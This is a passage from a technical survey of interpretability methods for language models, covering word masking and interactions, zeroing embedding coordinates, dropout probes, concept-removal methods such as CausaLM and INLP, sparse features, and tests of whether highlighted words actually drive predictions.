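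In "Her acting never fails to impress", SPEX finds the interaction between "never" and "fails", while methods that score single words give both a positive score. On film reviews and two question-answering datasets, SPEX's predictions for new random maskings were up to about 20% more accurate than those of single-word methods. For a question about a text of 128 sentences, its top three-way interaction was exactly the three sentences people had marked as necessary for the answer.

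Kang and colleagues also examined a failure of GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, on an altered version of the trolley problem, a moral dilemma. In their version, the trolley was heading away from the five people, so there was no reason to pull the lever. The model still answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. Using SPEX, they found that both instances of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model towards the wrong answer. This is consistent with the model responding to the familiar version of the puzzle, but one example can't establish that.

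SPEX needs about 20,000 runs for a text with 100 words or other units. At the prices Valdes Gonzalez reported for film reviews, that many runs would cost 24 to 66 cents with a fine-tuned encoder and 17 to 42 dollars with a prompted model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of runs about tenfold in *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a set of words has a large coefficient, the sets formed by removing one of its words usually do too. In sentiment and image-captioning examples, this held for more than 80% of those smaller sets.

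Decision trees are good at finding such patterns because they add one condition at a time. ProxySPEX masks words at random, fits a series of small trees to the outputs and extracts coefficients from them. About 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the trees' accuracy. On four datasets, ProxySPEX's predictions were roughly 15% to 25% more accurate than those of a linear model with one coefficient per word. Butler and colleagues found that the trees do poorly when a set of words matters but its smaller subsets don't. Their evidence that such sets are rare comes from interactions that SPEX had found in 40 examples.

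Interactions between words also differ from interactions between importance scores. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) reports that in Gemma 3, a Google language model, "embolism" raises the score of "pulmonary", while "pulmonary" lowers the score of "embolism". This asymmetry arises because the method behind these scores traces importance back through the network instead of removing words. Effects measured by removing words can't be asymmetric in this way. "Not" lowers the effect of "good" by 0.65, from +0.40 to −0.25, and "good" lowers the effect of "not" by the same amount, from −0.10 to −0.75.

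Masking can also create interactions that the words themselves don't cause. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces words in prompts with a mask token, as in "He is a [MASK] hand", and describes this as free of artefacts from unfamiliar input. The experiments on missingness bias are a reason to check that claim. If the first mask token in a text lowers the log-odds by 0.5 and further ones have no effect, then any two words that don't affect the model's output will have an interaction of 0 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = +0.5.

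## Dropping embedding dimensions and latent features

Masking "masterpiece" removes all of the classifier's input about that word. A researcher can instead set just one of the embedding's hundreds of coordinates to zero. In the invented four-word review, zeroing the first coordinate of every word produced a tie between the classifier's labels, while zeroing the second would have changed nothing. Such results are harder to interpret than word effects because a coordinate has no agreed meaning and several coordinates may contain the same information.

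### One dominant coordinate

Li and colleagues score a coordinate d by how much the model's loss rises when they set that coordinate to zero, relative to the loss before:

I(d) = (1/|E|) Σ [S(e, c, ¬d) − S(e, c)] / S(e, c)

The sum runs over a set E of labelled examples. S(e, c) is minus the log of the probability the model gives to the correct label c of example e, and ¬d marks the run with the coordinate at zero. (The formula printed in the paper subtracts in the other order, which would give important coordinates negative scores. The scores the paper reports have the sign used here.)

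If zeroing a coordinate lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.90 to 0.50, the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.69 and the score is 5.6. The same fall of 0.40, from 0.60 to 0.20, scores only 2.2 because the loss started higher. The average therefore depends heavily on examples where the model initially gave the correct label a high probability.

Li and colleagues trained small networks on eight tasks, such as tagging parts of speech, judging the sentiment of single words and predicting how common a word is. The inputs were pretrained word2vec and GloVe embeddings with 50 coordinates. With GloVe, coordinate 31 dominated almost every task. When they removed it and retrained the networks, coordinate 26 dominated instead. Importance spread over most of the other coordinates only after they removed both. The table shows results for four of the tasks.

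| GloVe coordinates used in training | Part of speech, accuracy | Word sentiment, accuracy | Suffix, accuracy | Word frequency, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 91% | 86% | 21% | 0.35 |
| Without 31 | 92% | 82% | 21% | 0.36 |
| Without 31 and 26 | 91% | 86% | 21% | 0.41 |
| All 50, with dropout | 86% | 82% | 24% | 0.86 |

Accuracy stayed about the same without the two coordinates. The drop in sentiment accuracy is about 17 of 446 test words and disappears in the next row, so it may be chance. Only the error in predicting word frequency grew noticeably, as expected, since both coordinates track frequency. Coordinate 31 accounts for 55% of the variance in frequency and coordinate 26 for 27%.

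The zeroing experiment correctly showed that the first network depended on coordinate 31. The tasks themselves do not require that coordinate, since a retrained network performed them without it.

Using zero as the reference value may also have exaggerated coordinate 31's importance. Suppose a coordinate equals 3 in every word's embedding and the model multiplies it by 0.5. The coordinate can't help the model tell words apart, yet setting it to zero lowers the output by 1.5. Replacing it with its average value would correctly give an effect of zero. Coordinate 31 does vary between words, but part of its score could still come from its typical value being far from zero.

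For both kinds of embedding, training with dropout spread importance more evenly over the coordinates. Coordinates 26 and 31 lost most of their influence except in predicting word frequency. Dropout also lowered accuracy on most tasks and more than doubled the error in predicting frequency (last row of the table).

### What random dropout of coordinates measures

Randomly dropping a word's embedding coordinates many times and averaging the classifier's outputs does not measure the word's importance.

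Standard dropout keeps each coordinate xⱼ with probability q, rescaling it to xⱼ/q, and otherwise sets it to 0. The new value has mean xⱼ and variance xⱼ²(1 − q)/q. If the model f is linear, its mean output depends only on the means of its inputs, so the mean output under dropout equals the original output, however much the word contributes.

If f is curved, one can approximate it near x by a Taylor expansion. The first-order terms average to zero because the random deviations do. The second-order terms that involve two different coordinates also average to zero, because dropout draws each coordinate independently. Only the squared deviations remain:

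mean of f after dropout − f(x) ≈ ½ × (1 − q)/q × Σ xⱼ² × ∂²f/∂xⱼ²

The mean shift therefore depends on how curved the model is near this text. In the invented review, the log-odds of "positive" are 2.0, and the first coordinate of "masterpiece" contributes 1.8 of that. With q = 0.5, dropout either sets this coordinate to zero or doubles it, so the log-odds become 0.2 or 3.8, and their mean is still 2.0. The corresponding probabilities are 0.55 and 0.98. Their mean is 0.76, down 0.12 from the original 0.88 and close to the 0.13 drop given by the formula. The mean probability falls because the probability curve flattens near 1. If the original probability were 0.5, the mean would not change, even if the coordinate still contributed 1.8.

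Measuring the effect requires comparing the runs that kept the coordinate with the runs that dropped it. In log-odds, the difference is 3.8 − 0.2 = 3.6. This is twice the effect of removing the coordinate, because dropout doubled the coordinate's value in the runs that kept it. In a linear model, multiplying the difference by q corrects this. It is simpler to switch off the rescaling, which is only useful in training.

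Measuring the effect of a whole word requires a single random draw that keeps or drops all of its embedding coordinates together. If a program draws separately for each of BERT's 768 coordinates and drops about half of them, it will almost never remove the whole word.

The same formula explains why training with dropout spreads importance. Suppose a network predicts a number y as a weighted sum of its inputs, with a loss equal to the squared error. Dropout then adds exactly

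(1 − q)/q × Σ wⱼ² xⱼ²

to the average loss, where wⱼ is the weight on coordinate j. If two coordinates are copies of each other, both equal to 1, and their weights must add up to 1, then putting all the weight on one copy gives a sum of 1. Splitting the weight equally gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Without dropout the two solutions are equally good, and with dropout the network does better by using both copies.

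### Coordinates depend on the choice of axes

Suppose a model's output is the dot product of a word's embedding and the weights (1, 0). For a word with the embedding (1, 0), the output is 1. Dropping the first coordinate lowers the output by 1 and dropping the second doesn't change it, so their effects are 1 and 0.

Rotating the weights and every embedding by 45 degrees leaves the model's output the same for every word but changes the effects of the two coordinates. The weights and this word's embedding both become (0.71, 0.71), so the effects are now 0.5 and 0.5, which still add up to 1. For another word, with the embedding (1, 3), the effects change from 1 and 0 to −1 and 2. After the rotation, the first coordinate seems to lower the output for this word, although the output is still 1.

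In the GloVe experiment, Li and colleagues' networks first multiply the embeddings by a weight matrix. Someone could therefore rotate all the GloVe vectors and adjust that matrix to match without changing any predictions. Coordinate 31 would no longer stand out, because its contents would be mixed into many new coordinates, but the network would depend on word frequency exactly as before.

Hidden units are less arbitrary than embedding dimensions because the network applies a non-linear function to each unit separately, so rotating the units just before that step would change what the network computes. Zeroing a whole embedding also avoids this arbitrariness, because rotation does not change the zero vector.

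Another solution is to remove a direction instead of a coordinate. If u is a unit vector, then x − (u·x)u is the embedding x without its component along u. Zeroing a coordinate is the special case in which u lies along an axis. Rotating u along with the embeddings leaves the effect unchanged. The difficulty is finding a direction that corresponds to something meaningful.

### A learned dropout rate for each word

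VMASK, the method from Chen and Ji that learns a dropout rate for each word in the vocabulary, works on whole embeddings and so does not depend on axes. It inserts a layer of random switches R between the embeddings and the rest of the classifier. Each switch multiplies a word's embedding by 1 or 0. A small network computes the probability of 1 from the embedding itself, and trains together with the classifier to maximise

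average of log p(y | R, x) + β × H(R | x)

The first term rewards correct predictions. H is the entropy of the switches, weighted by β. It is highest when every word has a keep probability of one half, so a word's keep probability stays near one half unless keeping or dropping the word helps the classifier. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, the ten most frequent words had keep probabilities of about 0.5, while sentiment words such as "funnest" had probabilities above 0.8, even when the words were rare.

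After training, VMASK stops sampling random masks and multiplies each word's embedding by the probability of keeping it. This shrinks the embedding of an uninformative word to about half its original size.

Chen and Ji tested three types of classifier on seven datasets, and VMASK raised accuracy in all 21 combinations, by 0.01 to 2.6 percentage points. They also deleted the five words that LIME ranked highest in each text and measured how far the probability of the predicted label fell. For BERT on short film reviews, the average fall was 47 percentage points with VMASK and 36 without it. Chen and Ji interpret the larger fall as better interpretability, but the two models were trained differently, and Crothers and colleagues showed that such comparisons can easily reflect how the models react to altered text.

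A keep probability has no sign and is the same in every context, so it does not measure a word's effect. "Funnest" and an equally informative insult could have the same keep probability, and "good" would have the same one in "not good" as in "good". Measuring an effect still requires removing the word from the trained classifier's input. VMASK trains the classifier on texts with zeroed embeddings, which makes inputs with a word removed more like its training data. This helps least for the words that matter most, because they are rarely zeroed in training. A word with a keep probability of 0.95 was missing from only one in twenty of its training appearances.

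### Information stored in more than one place

Researchers often test whether a network represents some property of a text by training a smaller model, called a probe, to predict the property from the network's internal vectors. If the probe succeeds, the vectors contain the information, but the network may never use it.

Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, used probes to guide changes to BERT's internal vectors. Their probes predict a sentence's parse tree, which shows how its words group together. For example, the gap in "The man saw the girl and the dog ... tall" takes "were" if "the girl and the dog" group together, and "was" if "the dog" begins a new clause. Tucker, Qian and Levy adjusted the vectors in small steps until the probe reported the parse they wanted, then ran the remaining layers. Predictions changed in the expected direction for a BERT trained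 to fill in missing words but not for one fine-tuned to answer questions, which suggested that the question-answering model did not use the parse.

A follow-up paper, *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022), gives another possible reason for the negative result. Suppose a vector contains two copies of the same fact, (1, 1), and the rest of the network uses only the first copy. A probe may learn from the second. If a researcher then changes the vector until the probe's answer flips from 1 to −1, the vector becomes (1, −1) and the network's output stays the same. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the fact.

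Tucker, Eisape and colleagues solve this by putting a dropout layer in front of the probe while it trains. Because either copy may be missing on any pass, the probe learns to use both, for the reason given by the penalty formula above. Flipping the probe's answer then changes both copies to (−1, −1), and the network's output changes too. They switch the probe's dropout off when they alter the vectors.

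They first checked whether BERT stores syntax redundantly. They split its 768-number fourth-layer vectors into two halves and estimated how much information each half contains about a word's depth in the parse tree. In the model that fills in missing words, the first half had 2.2 nats (a unit of information), the second 2.6 and the whole vector 2.7. If the halves had no information in common, the whole would have had 4.8. The question-answering model was even more redundant, with 2.7 nats in the first half, 2.8 in the second and 2.8 in the whole vector.

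The dropout probes revealed effects that ordinary probes had missed. In the model that fills in missing words, ordinary probes for word depth had little or no effect on the choice between "was" and "were", while probes trained with 40% dropout had a much larger effect. The question-answering model now responded too. Given "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?", its answer shifted towards the one that fitted the imposed parse. On three sets of such questions, depth probes had a larger effect with any amount of dropout than with none. The effect was weaker for relative clauses ("the women and the men who were tall") and for phrases like "with the telescope".

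Dropout probes change more of the vector, but two findings count against the idea that they have larger effects simply because they disturb the model more. The effects went in opposite directions for the two parses of the same sentence, which random damage would not cause. And when Tucker and colleagues used the method to impose the correct parse on 288 difficult questions, the model's answers improved. The larger effects do not come from better parsing either, since the dropout probes were slightly worse than ordinary ones at predicting parse trees.

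In two models fine-tuned to predict whether one sentence follows from another, no probe changed the output probabilities by more than one percentage point. This result is hard to interpret because both models predicted "yes, it follows" for every test sentence, including the unaltered ones. If a model confidently predicts the same label for every input, its output might not change even when a probe alters information the model uses.

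### A few units with learned replacement values

A probe's intervention may alter hundreds of coordinates. De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, look for the smallest group of hidden units that can change a prediction. They replace the hidden state h with

(1 − m) × h + m × b

where m contains a 1 for each unit to change and a 0 for the rest, and b contains the replacement values. Training chooses both. It tries to make the model prefer a different word, for example "admire" over "admires", while changing as few units as possible. A further penalty discourages changes to the model's predictions elsewhere in the sentence.

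The model was an LSTM that predicts the next word and has 1,300 hidden units. Changing five of them at the subject of the sentence switched the verb between singular and plural in 88.8% of cases. Switching between "he" and "she" after the name of a profession took an average of 5.7 units and worked in 95.8% of cases. When De Cao, Schmid and colleagues changed units at every word instead, the success rates rose to 99.3% and 100%, with about three units each. They repeated the verb experiment on five newly trained models and found similarly sized groups of units.

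Earlier researchers had found two of these units by setting units to zero one at a time. The learned replacement values show why zero can be a poor reference state. For one of the two units, the learned value is −1.00 for producing a singular verb and +0.52 for producing a plural one. Because zero lies between these values, setting the unit to zero moves the model's record of grammatical number to an intermediate value rather than switching it off.

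The experiment shows that changing these units is enough to change the verb, but not that the units are necessary or that the model stores grammatical number nowhere else. De Cao and colleagues suspect that other units hold the information later in the sentence and that the five units only set it up. Because training picks whatever values flip the prediction, the units may rarely take those values on ordinary text.

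### Training a model to forget a concept

Some properties of a text, such as its topic or the gender of the person it describes, are spread over many words and many units. Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021), in *CausaLM*, estimate the effect of such a concept by training a second copy of BERT to forget it. They continue BERT's original training with a modified loss:

loss = language loss + control loss − λ × concept loss

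The concept loss measures how badly a small classifier detects the concept from BERT's vectors. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce this loss and BERT's own weights to increase it. The control loss trains BERT to keep information about a second concept that often occurs with the first, so that it isn't removed too. For example, when the target concept is adjectives, the control task is to recognise all the other parts of speech.

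They then train one classifier on the ordinary BERT and another on the forgetful one, and run both on the same texts. For each text, they add up the absolute differences between the two classifiers' class probabilities. The average of these sums over all texts is the estimated effect.

For three concepts, the CausaLM researchers could compare their estimate with a measured effect. They deleted all the adjectives from product and film reviews, and they swapped names and pronouns in template sentences to change a person's gender or race. They also repeated each experiment after making the concept strongly predictive of the label in the training data. The table compares CausaLM with a simple comparison of texts that have the concept and texts that don't. It also includes INLP (iterative nullspace projection), Ravfogel and colleagues' method, which repeatedly finds a direction from which a linear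 classifier can predict the concept and removes it from the vectors.

| Concept and training data | Measured effect | CausaLM | INLP | Texts with and without the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives, balanced | 0.397 | 0.385 | not tested | 0.010 |
| Adjectives, biased | 0.634 | 0.603 | not tested | 0.126 |
| Gender, balanced | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.313 | 0.020 |
| Gender, biased | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.437 | 0.057 |
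| Race, balanced | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.591 | 0.080 |
| Race, biased | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.650 | 0.190 |

CausaLM's estimate was closest to the true effect in every row. Feder and colleagues suggest that INLP overestimates because it has no control concept, so it removes related information too. CausaLM's relative error was largest where the true effect was small, and for race in the balanced data its estimate was more than three times too high. One likely reason is that two separately trained classifiers will disagree slightly on most texts, and because the differences are absolute, they add up instead of cancelling out.

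For gender and race, CausaLM's estimate may also differ from the measured effect even if the method works perfectly, because the measured effect comes from swapping one value for another, while CausaLM removes the concept. In a simple linear model, going from "woman" to "man" is twice as far as going from "woman" to no gender. Another reason for caution is that CausaLM compares two classifiers, and the one trained on the forgetful BERT may learn substitutes for the concept, as a classifier retrained on masked text can.

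The forgetful BERT can also make classifiers more accurate. When Feder and colleagues trained classifiers on the data with the biased topics and tested them on balanced data, accuracy was 74.2% with the forgetful BERT and 58.4% with the ordinary one.

### A test against reviews that people rewrote

Template sentences are much simpler than real reviews. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built a more realistic test, *CEBaB*, and used it to evaluate methods including CausaLM and INLP. They took 2,299 restaurant reviews and paid people to rewrite them so that only one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) changed. Given "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", a writer might change "excellent lobster" to "terrible lobster", or leave the lobster out. Leaving it out is like masking the phrase, except that the writer keeps the sentence fluent. Five people rated each of the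 15,089 texts, including the originals.

The measured effect is the classifier's output on the rewritten review minus its output on the original. For a BERT classifier that predicts one to five stars, changing the food from bad to good raised the prediction by 1.90 stars on average. Human raters gave 1.84 more stars for the same change. Changing the service from bad to good raised the prediction by 1.42 stars but the human ratings by only 0.98, so service affected the classifier more than it affected people.

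Abraham and colleagues then used each method to predict the effect for every pair of reviews. Their baseline finds another real review with the aspect ratings the rewritten one should have and uses the classifier's output on that review, so it needs no access to the inside of the model. A second simple method, S-Learner, fits a regression that predicts the classifier's output from the four aspect ratings. In the table, lower numbers are better.

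| Method | Total error | Error in direction | Error in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Similar real review | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| CausaLM | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| INLP | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

INLP predicted the direction of an effect about as well as the baseline, but neither INLP nor CausaLM predicted the size of an effect better than random guessing. On GPT-2, INLP did no better than chance on direction either.

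The comparison is somewhat unfair to CausaLM and INLP. They can only estimate what happens when an aspect disappears from a review, while many of the rewrites turn praise into criticism or the reverse. The baseline and S-Learner also receive the direction of the change and predicted aspect ratings, which neither method uses. But for someone who wants to know what a classifier would do if the food had been bad, a similar real review provides a better answer than either method.

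The test is also stricter than the one in the CausaLM paper, which required a method to match the average size of an effect over a dataset. Here, a method has to predict the change in every class probability for each review, so errors that would cancel out in an average still count. The rewritten reviews are an imperfect standard, since two writers given the same task sometimes produced reviews with different ratings, though most of these pairs differed by at most one star.

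Abraham and colleagues note that INLP and the baseline both use the original classifier, whereas CausaLM trains a new one. They suggest that this may explain part of the difference between the two concept-removal methods.

### Sparse features

More recent work tries to learn meaningful features without choosing the concepts in advance. Single hidden units often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of features, of which only a few are active at a time. A transcoder is a close relative that uses such a list to predict a layer's output from its input:

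layer output ≈ h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + ... + constant

Here hᵢ is the strength of feature i on the current token and dᵢ is the direction in which it pushes the output. Dropping feature i means subtracting hᵢdᵢ and running the rest of the network.

Most features are zero on most tokens, so zero is a more natural reference state here than it was for embedding coordinates, although zeroing a feature may still leave an unusual combination of active features. The features only approximate the layer's output, so replacing that output with the sum of the remaining features includes the approximation error in the measured effect. Subtracting hᵢdᵢ from the layer's actual output leaves that error in both runs, so it does not count as part of the feature's effect.

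Dropping many thousands of features one at a time takes too many runs, so researchers often use a shortcut. Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, multiply each feature's strength by the gradient of the output with respect to it. This product equals the effect of dropping the feature if the model is linear, but it can miss the effect completely in other models. Suppose the output rises by the same amount as the feature's strength until the strength reaches 1, then stays level. At a strength of 3, the gradient is zero and so is the product, but dropping the feature lowers the output by 1.

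Cho, Roh and Kim sampled 500 different answers from Qwen3-8B, an open language model, for each of 300 ambiguous questions. They grouped the answers both by meaning and by which features of the question had contributed to them. Answers with the same meaning sometimes came from quite different features, and answers with different meanings sometimes came from similar features. An explanation of one answer may therefore not apply to a paraphrase of it.

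Since the scores are only approximations, Cho and colleagues also intervened on the model, strengthening the features typical of one group of answers and measuring whether this made the model favour that group over the others. They report that these steering experiments support the link between the features and the answers. But unlike dropping, steering tests whether more of a feature would change the output, and a model can respond to an artificially strong feature that made no difference to its original answer.

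Redundancy is also a problem for sparse features. If one feature responds to praise in general and another to praise for acting, dropping them one at a time may miss the influence of both, just as masking single words missed the influence of "superb" and "moving". Dropping random sets of features would reveal this influence.

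## What word effects show about how a model decides

A table of word effects records how much removing particular words from particular texts changed a model's output. An account of how the model decides must also predict its output on untested texts. Researchers have drawn conclusions from such tables that range from "these words matter" to the much stronger "the model follows this rule".

### Sentiment words in three networks

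Li and colleagues erased one word at a time from film-review sentences and measured the effect on three networks that sort sentences into five classes, from very negative to very positive. The simple recurrent network was 45.3% accurate. The LSTM, which has gates that control what it keeps as it processes a sentence, was 50.1% accurate, and the bidirectional LSTM was 52.6% accurate. As with embedding coordinates, a word's score is the rise in loss divided by the original loss, here averaged over all test sentences that contain the word.

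| Erased word | Bidirectional LSTM | LSTM | Simple recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| greatest | 9.46 | 5.59 | 0.74 |
| wonderful | 9.52 | 3.29 | 0.70 |
| worst | 7.74 | 4.70 | 0.97 |
| hated | 6.56 | 3.51 | 4.34 |
| love | 1.68 | 1.79 | 1.00 |
| disaster | 3.73 | 3.36 | 0.02 |

The scores are easy to interpret within each network. "Masterpiece", "dreadful" and "pathetic" are among the top ten words for all three networks, so all three respond strongly to words that express an opinion.

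Comparing the networks is harder because dividing by the original loss gives higher scores to a network that was already confident of the correct label. The more accurate networks were probably also more confident, which would raise their scores even if they used such words in the same way. The scores therefore may not support Li and colleagues' conclusion that the LSTMs are more sensitive to these words, presumably because of their gates.

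Some scores are negative, which means that the network predicts the correct label better without the word. Li and colleagues use these words to look for the causes of errors, and they describe four patterns:

- The word describes the story, not the quality of the film, such as "shame" in a positive review of a film about hatred.
- The context reverses the word's usual meaning, as in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer".
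- The word is hypothetical or ironic, as in "i should be enjoying this".
- The word belongs to a concession, as in "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams".

Erasing "revelatory" from the last sentence cut the loss by 90%. The probability of the correct label may have risen from 0.10 to 0.79, which would correct an error, or from 0.90 to 0.99, in which case the network was already right. Even a network that handled "but" perfectly might improve, because human readers would also find the sentence more negative without "revelatory". Negative scores are useful for finding sentences worth examining. To test whether the network ignores the concession, one could replace "but" with "and" and check whether the effect of "revelatory" changes.

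### Highlighted words against random words

Masking almost any words changes a classifier's output somewhat, so masking the words a method ranks highest is a weak test of its scores unless randomly chosen words are also masked for comparison.

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*. Their method starts from the direction that represents the correct answer in the model's last layer and traces it back to the input tokens. They set the embeddings of the top-ranked tokens to zero in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tracked the probability of the correct answer as the number of zeroed tokens grew. The table gives the area under the resulting curve, so lower numbers mean the chosen tokens mattered more.

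| How the tokens were chosen | Film reviews | Questions about a paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 84.4 | 50.6 |
| Gradients | 84.5 | 50.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 81.3 | 17.9 |
| Average attention | 79.9 | 17.1 |
| Layer-wise target propagation | 69.3 | 17.7 |

Plain gradients did no better than chance on film reviews and barely better on questions. Three methods did much better than chance on questions, but two of them did only slightly better than chance on reviews. One likely reason is that the answer to a question depends on a few words of the paragraph, while a review's verdict appears in many places, so the model can still classify the review without a few of them.

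A random control also helps when the output is not an answer. Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *XU-RS*, study random-set language models, which can assign probability to a group of answers without dividing it among them. Suppose such a model gives 0.1 to answer B, 0.1 to answer C and 0.8 to "B or C". The probability of C then lies between 0.1 and 0.9, and the width of this range, 0.8, represents the model's uncertainty about C. Achara and colleagues scored each token by its influence on the width, zeroed the embedding of the top-ranked token and computed

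advantage = |change in width for the top token| − average |change in width| for 20 random tokens

On 100 MedQA questions per model, the top tokens influenced the width more than random tokens did. The average advantage was 0.038 for SmolLM3-3B (95% confidence interval 0.024 to 0.053) and 0.045 for Llama-2-7B (0.030 to 0.062), or about four points on a scale of 100. The formula ignores the sign of each change, so it can't show whether a token made the model more or less certain. The width also predicts wrong answers less well than a low probability for the chosen answer does. It ranked errors above correct answers 63% of the time for SmolLM3-3B and 60% for Llama-2-7B, compared with 68% and 67% for the probability.

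Achara and colleagues acknowledge that they used the same number of random tokens as top tokens but did not match them by kind. Suppose zeroing any noun changes the width by 0.05, zeroing any other word changes it by 0.01, and half of the words are nouns. A method that always picked a noun, whatever the question, would have an average advantage over random tokens of 0.05 − 0.03 = 0.02. Comparing nouns with nouns would remove this advantage.

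Achara and colleagues also found that scores can accurately explain the wrong difference. In one artificial medical question, adding a test result reduced the width by 0.479. To compute the scores, they had to fit the version without the result into the token positions of the version with it. The width was 0.003 larger with the test result than in this altered version. The scores added up to almost exactly 0.003, so they explained this small increase instead of the 0.479 reduction that a reader would want to understand.

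### Highlighted words that do not carry the decision

In a study of dementia detection, masking gave a reason to distrust the highlighted words. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, examined a BERT model that receives the transcript of a person describing a picture, followed by an unfinished sentence about the diagnosis. The model fills the gap with a word such as "healthy" or "dementia". They compared it with an ordinary BERT classifier and with one that receives the same extra sentence but doesn't use the gap for its prediction. They trained each model five times and tested it each time on 48 transcripts, half of them from people with dementia. Over the five runs, the gap-filling model made 199 correct decisions out of 240, and the other two made 194 each.

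Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde used integrated gradients to rank the tokens that seemed to raise the predicted probability of dementia. Their deletion test masks the top-ranked tokens and measures how far the probability falls. Their insertion test restores masked tokens and measures how far it rises. Positive numbers in the table mean that the top-ranked tokens supported the prediction.

| Model and test | Top 5% of tokens | Top 20% | Top 50% |
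|---|---|---|---|
| Gap-filling model, deletion | 0.008 | 0.006 | −0.032 |
| Gap-filling model, insertion | −0.019 | −0.035 | −0.092 |
| Ordinary classifier, deletion | 0.026 | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| Ordinary classifier, insertion | 0.037 | 0.081 | 0.122 |

In the most accurate model, restoring the supposed evidence for dementia lowered the predicted probability of dementia. The classifier with the extra sentence behaved like the ordinary one, so the extra sentence alone does not explain the difference.

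The highlighted words were also hard to interpret medically. "Reach" and "cookies", which describe the picture, counted towards a dementia prediction, as did "something" and "well". "Okay" and "uh" counted against it, although other research has linked fillers to cognitive impairment. When Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde also used SHAP to score the gap-filling model's tokens, the two methods gave the same direction for only 11 of 20 top tokens.

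The gap-filling model classified 83% of cases correctly, so these results don't show that it ignores the transcript. Its evidence may be spread over many words, or integrated gradients may have picked the wrong ones. Missingness bias is another possible explanation, which Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde mention for the texts with half of the tokens masked. Masking the same number of random tokens would help separate these explanations. Until then, a doctor should not treat the highlighted words as the reasons for a prediction.

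### Influential words that a model calls inessential

A word can also have an effect without seeming relevant. Jiang and colleagues give an example from a language model's written reasoning. The model's most likely next word was "complete", with a probability of 14.4%. Deleting an "and" 17 words earlier lowered this to 8.5%, which made "significant" the most likely word, at 12.1%. When asked, the same model predicted that deleting "and" would change nothing.

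The effect is real, but it changed the most likely next word only because the two candidates were close. One different word can still change the rest of the reasoning. Across four models and three sets of questions, the models denied the influence of between 11% and 80% of the words whose removal had changed the next word. For one model, three researchers checked 50 such words each and judged 87% of the 150 unnecessary for that step of the reasoning.

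Jiang and colleagues then tested whether these influences do harm. They measured how much deleting each word of the question changed the average log-probability of the model's whole response, and asked the model whether the response depended on that word. To suppress the most influential word that the model called inessential, they zeroed its keys and values, then let the model answer again. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

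| Suppressed word | Qwen-3.5-4B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 86.5% |
| Most influential word of all | 44.2% | 67.9% |
| Most influential word called essential | 71.7% | 82.0% |
| Most influential word called inessential | 81.2% | 87.8% |
| Another inessential word, chosen at random | 75.6% | 87.0% |

Suppressing one supposedly unimportant word raised Qwen's accuracy by 8.9 points. Suppressing a random inessential word raised it by 3.3 points, so more than a third of the gain may come from removing any inessential word. Gemma gained less, partly because the procedure found a word to suppress in only 16% of its questions, compared with 92% for Qwen.

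Jiang and colleagues attribute the large gap between the second and fourth rows mainly to the model's judgement of which words are essential, but the numbers do not fit this explanation. If the model judged every word, the most influential word overall would be either the top essential word or the top inessential one. Suppressing it could then give a wrong answer only on questions where suppressing one of those two words did, which for Qwen is at most 28.3% + 18.8% = 47.1% of the questions, but the actual error rate was 55.8%. The two filtered conditions probably also had a rule that protected numbers, since the paper mentions one elsewhere. If so, the fall in accuracy to 44.2% would mostly show that a model can't solve a maths problem with a number missing.

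The model's judgements also don't rest on self-knowledge alone, because Jiang and colleagues told it in the instructions that common words such as "the" are almost always filler and that numbers are almost always essential. They did not test neutral wording. Qwen's accuracy rose slightly further, to 82.7% and 83.0%, when each of two outside models did the judging instead. The experiment is good evidence that some influential words in a question make these models' answers worse, but weaker evidence about the models' knowledge of their own reasoning.

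### Wanted and unwanted sensitivity

For some tasks, logic determines which changes should affect the answer. Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas (2023), in *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Neural NLI Models*, use pairs of sentences that differ in one term. "I do not have any sugar" implies "I do not have any brown sugar". Without the negation, the implication reverses, and having brown sugar implies having sugar. The correct answer therefore depends on which term is more general and whether the context reverses the implication.

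They changed either the context or the pair of terms, sometimes so that the correct answer changed and sometimes so that it stayed the same. A follow-up paper, Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas (2024), *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models*, defines the effect as

effect = number of changed predictions / number of altered examples

This share should be close to 1 when the correct answer changes (wanted sensitivity) and close to 0 when it doesn't (unwanted sensitivity). The table shows the earlier paper's results for nearly 50,000 changes to the pair of terms.

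| Model and training data | Unwanted sensitivity | Wanted sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI and HELP | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| BART, MNLI and HELP | 0.27 | 0.77 |

BERT changed its answer about equally often whether or not it should have. The words clearly affected its output, but there is no sign that it used the relation between them. An ordinary table of word effects would not have shown this distinction.

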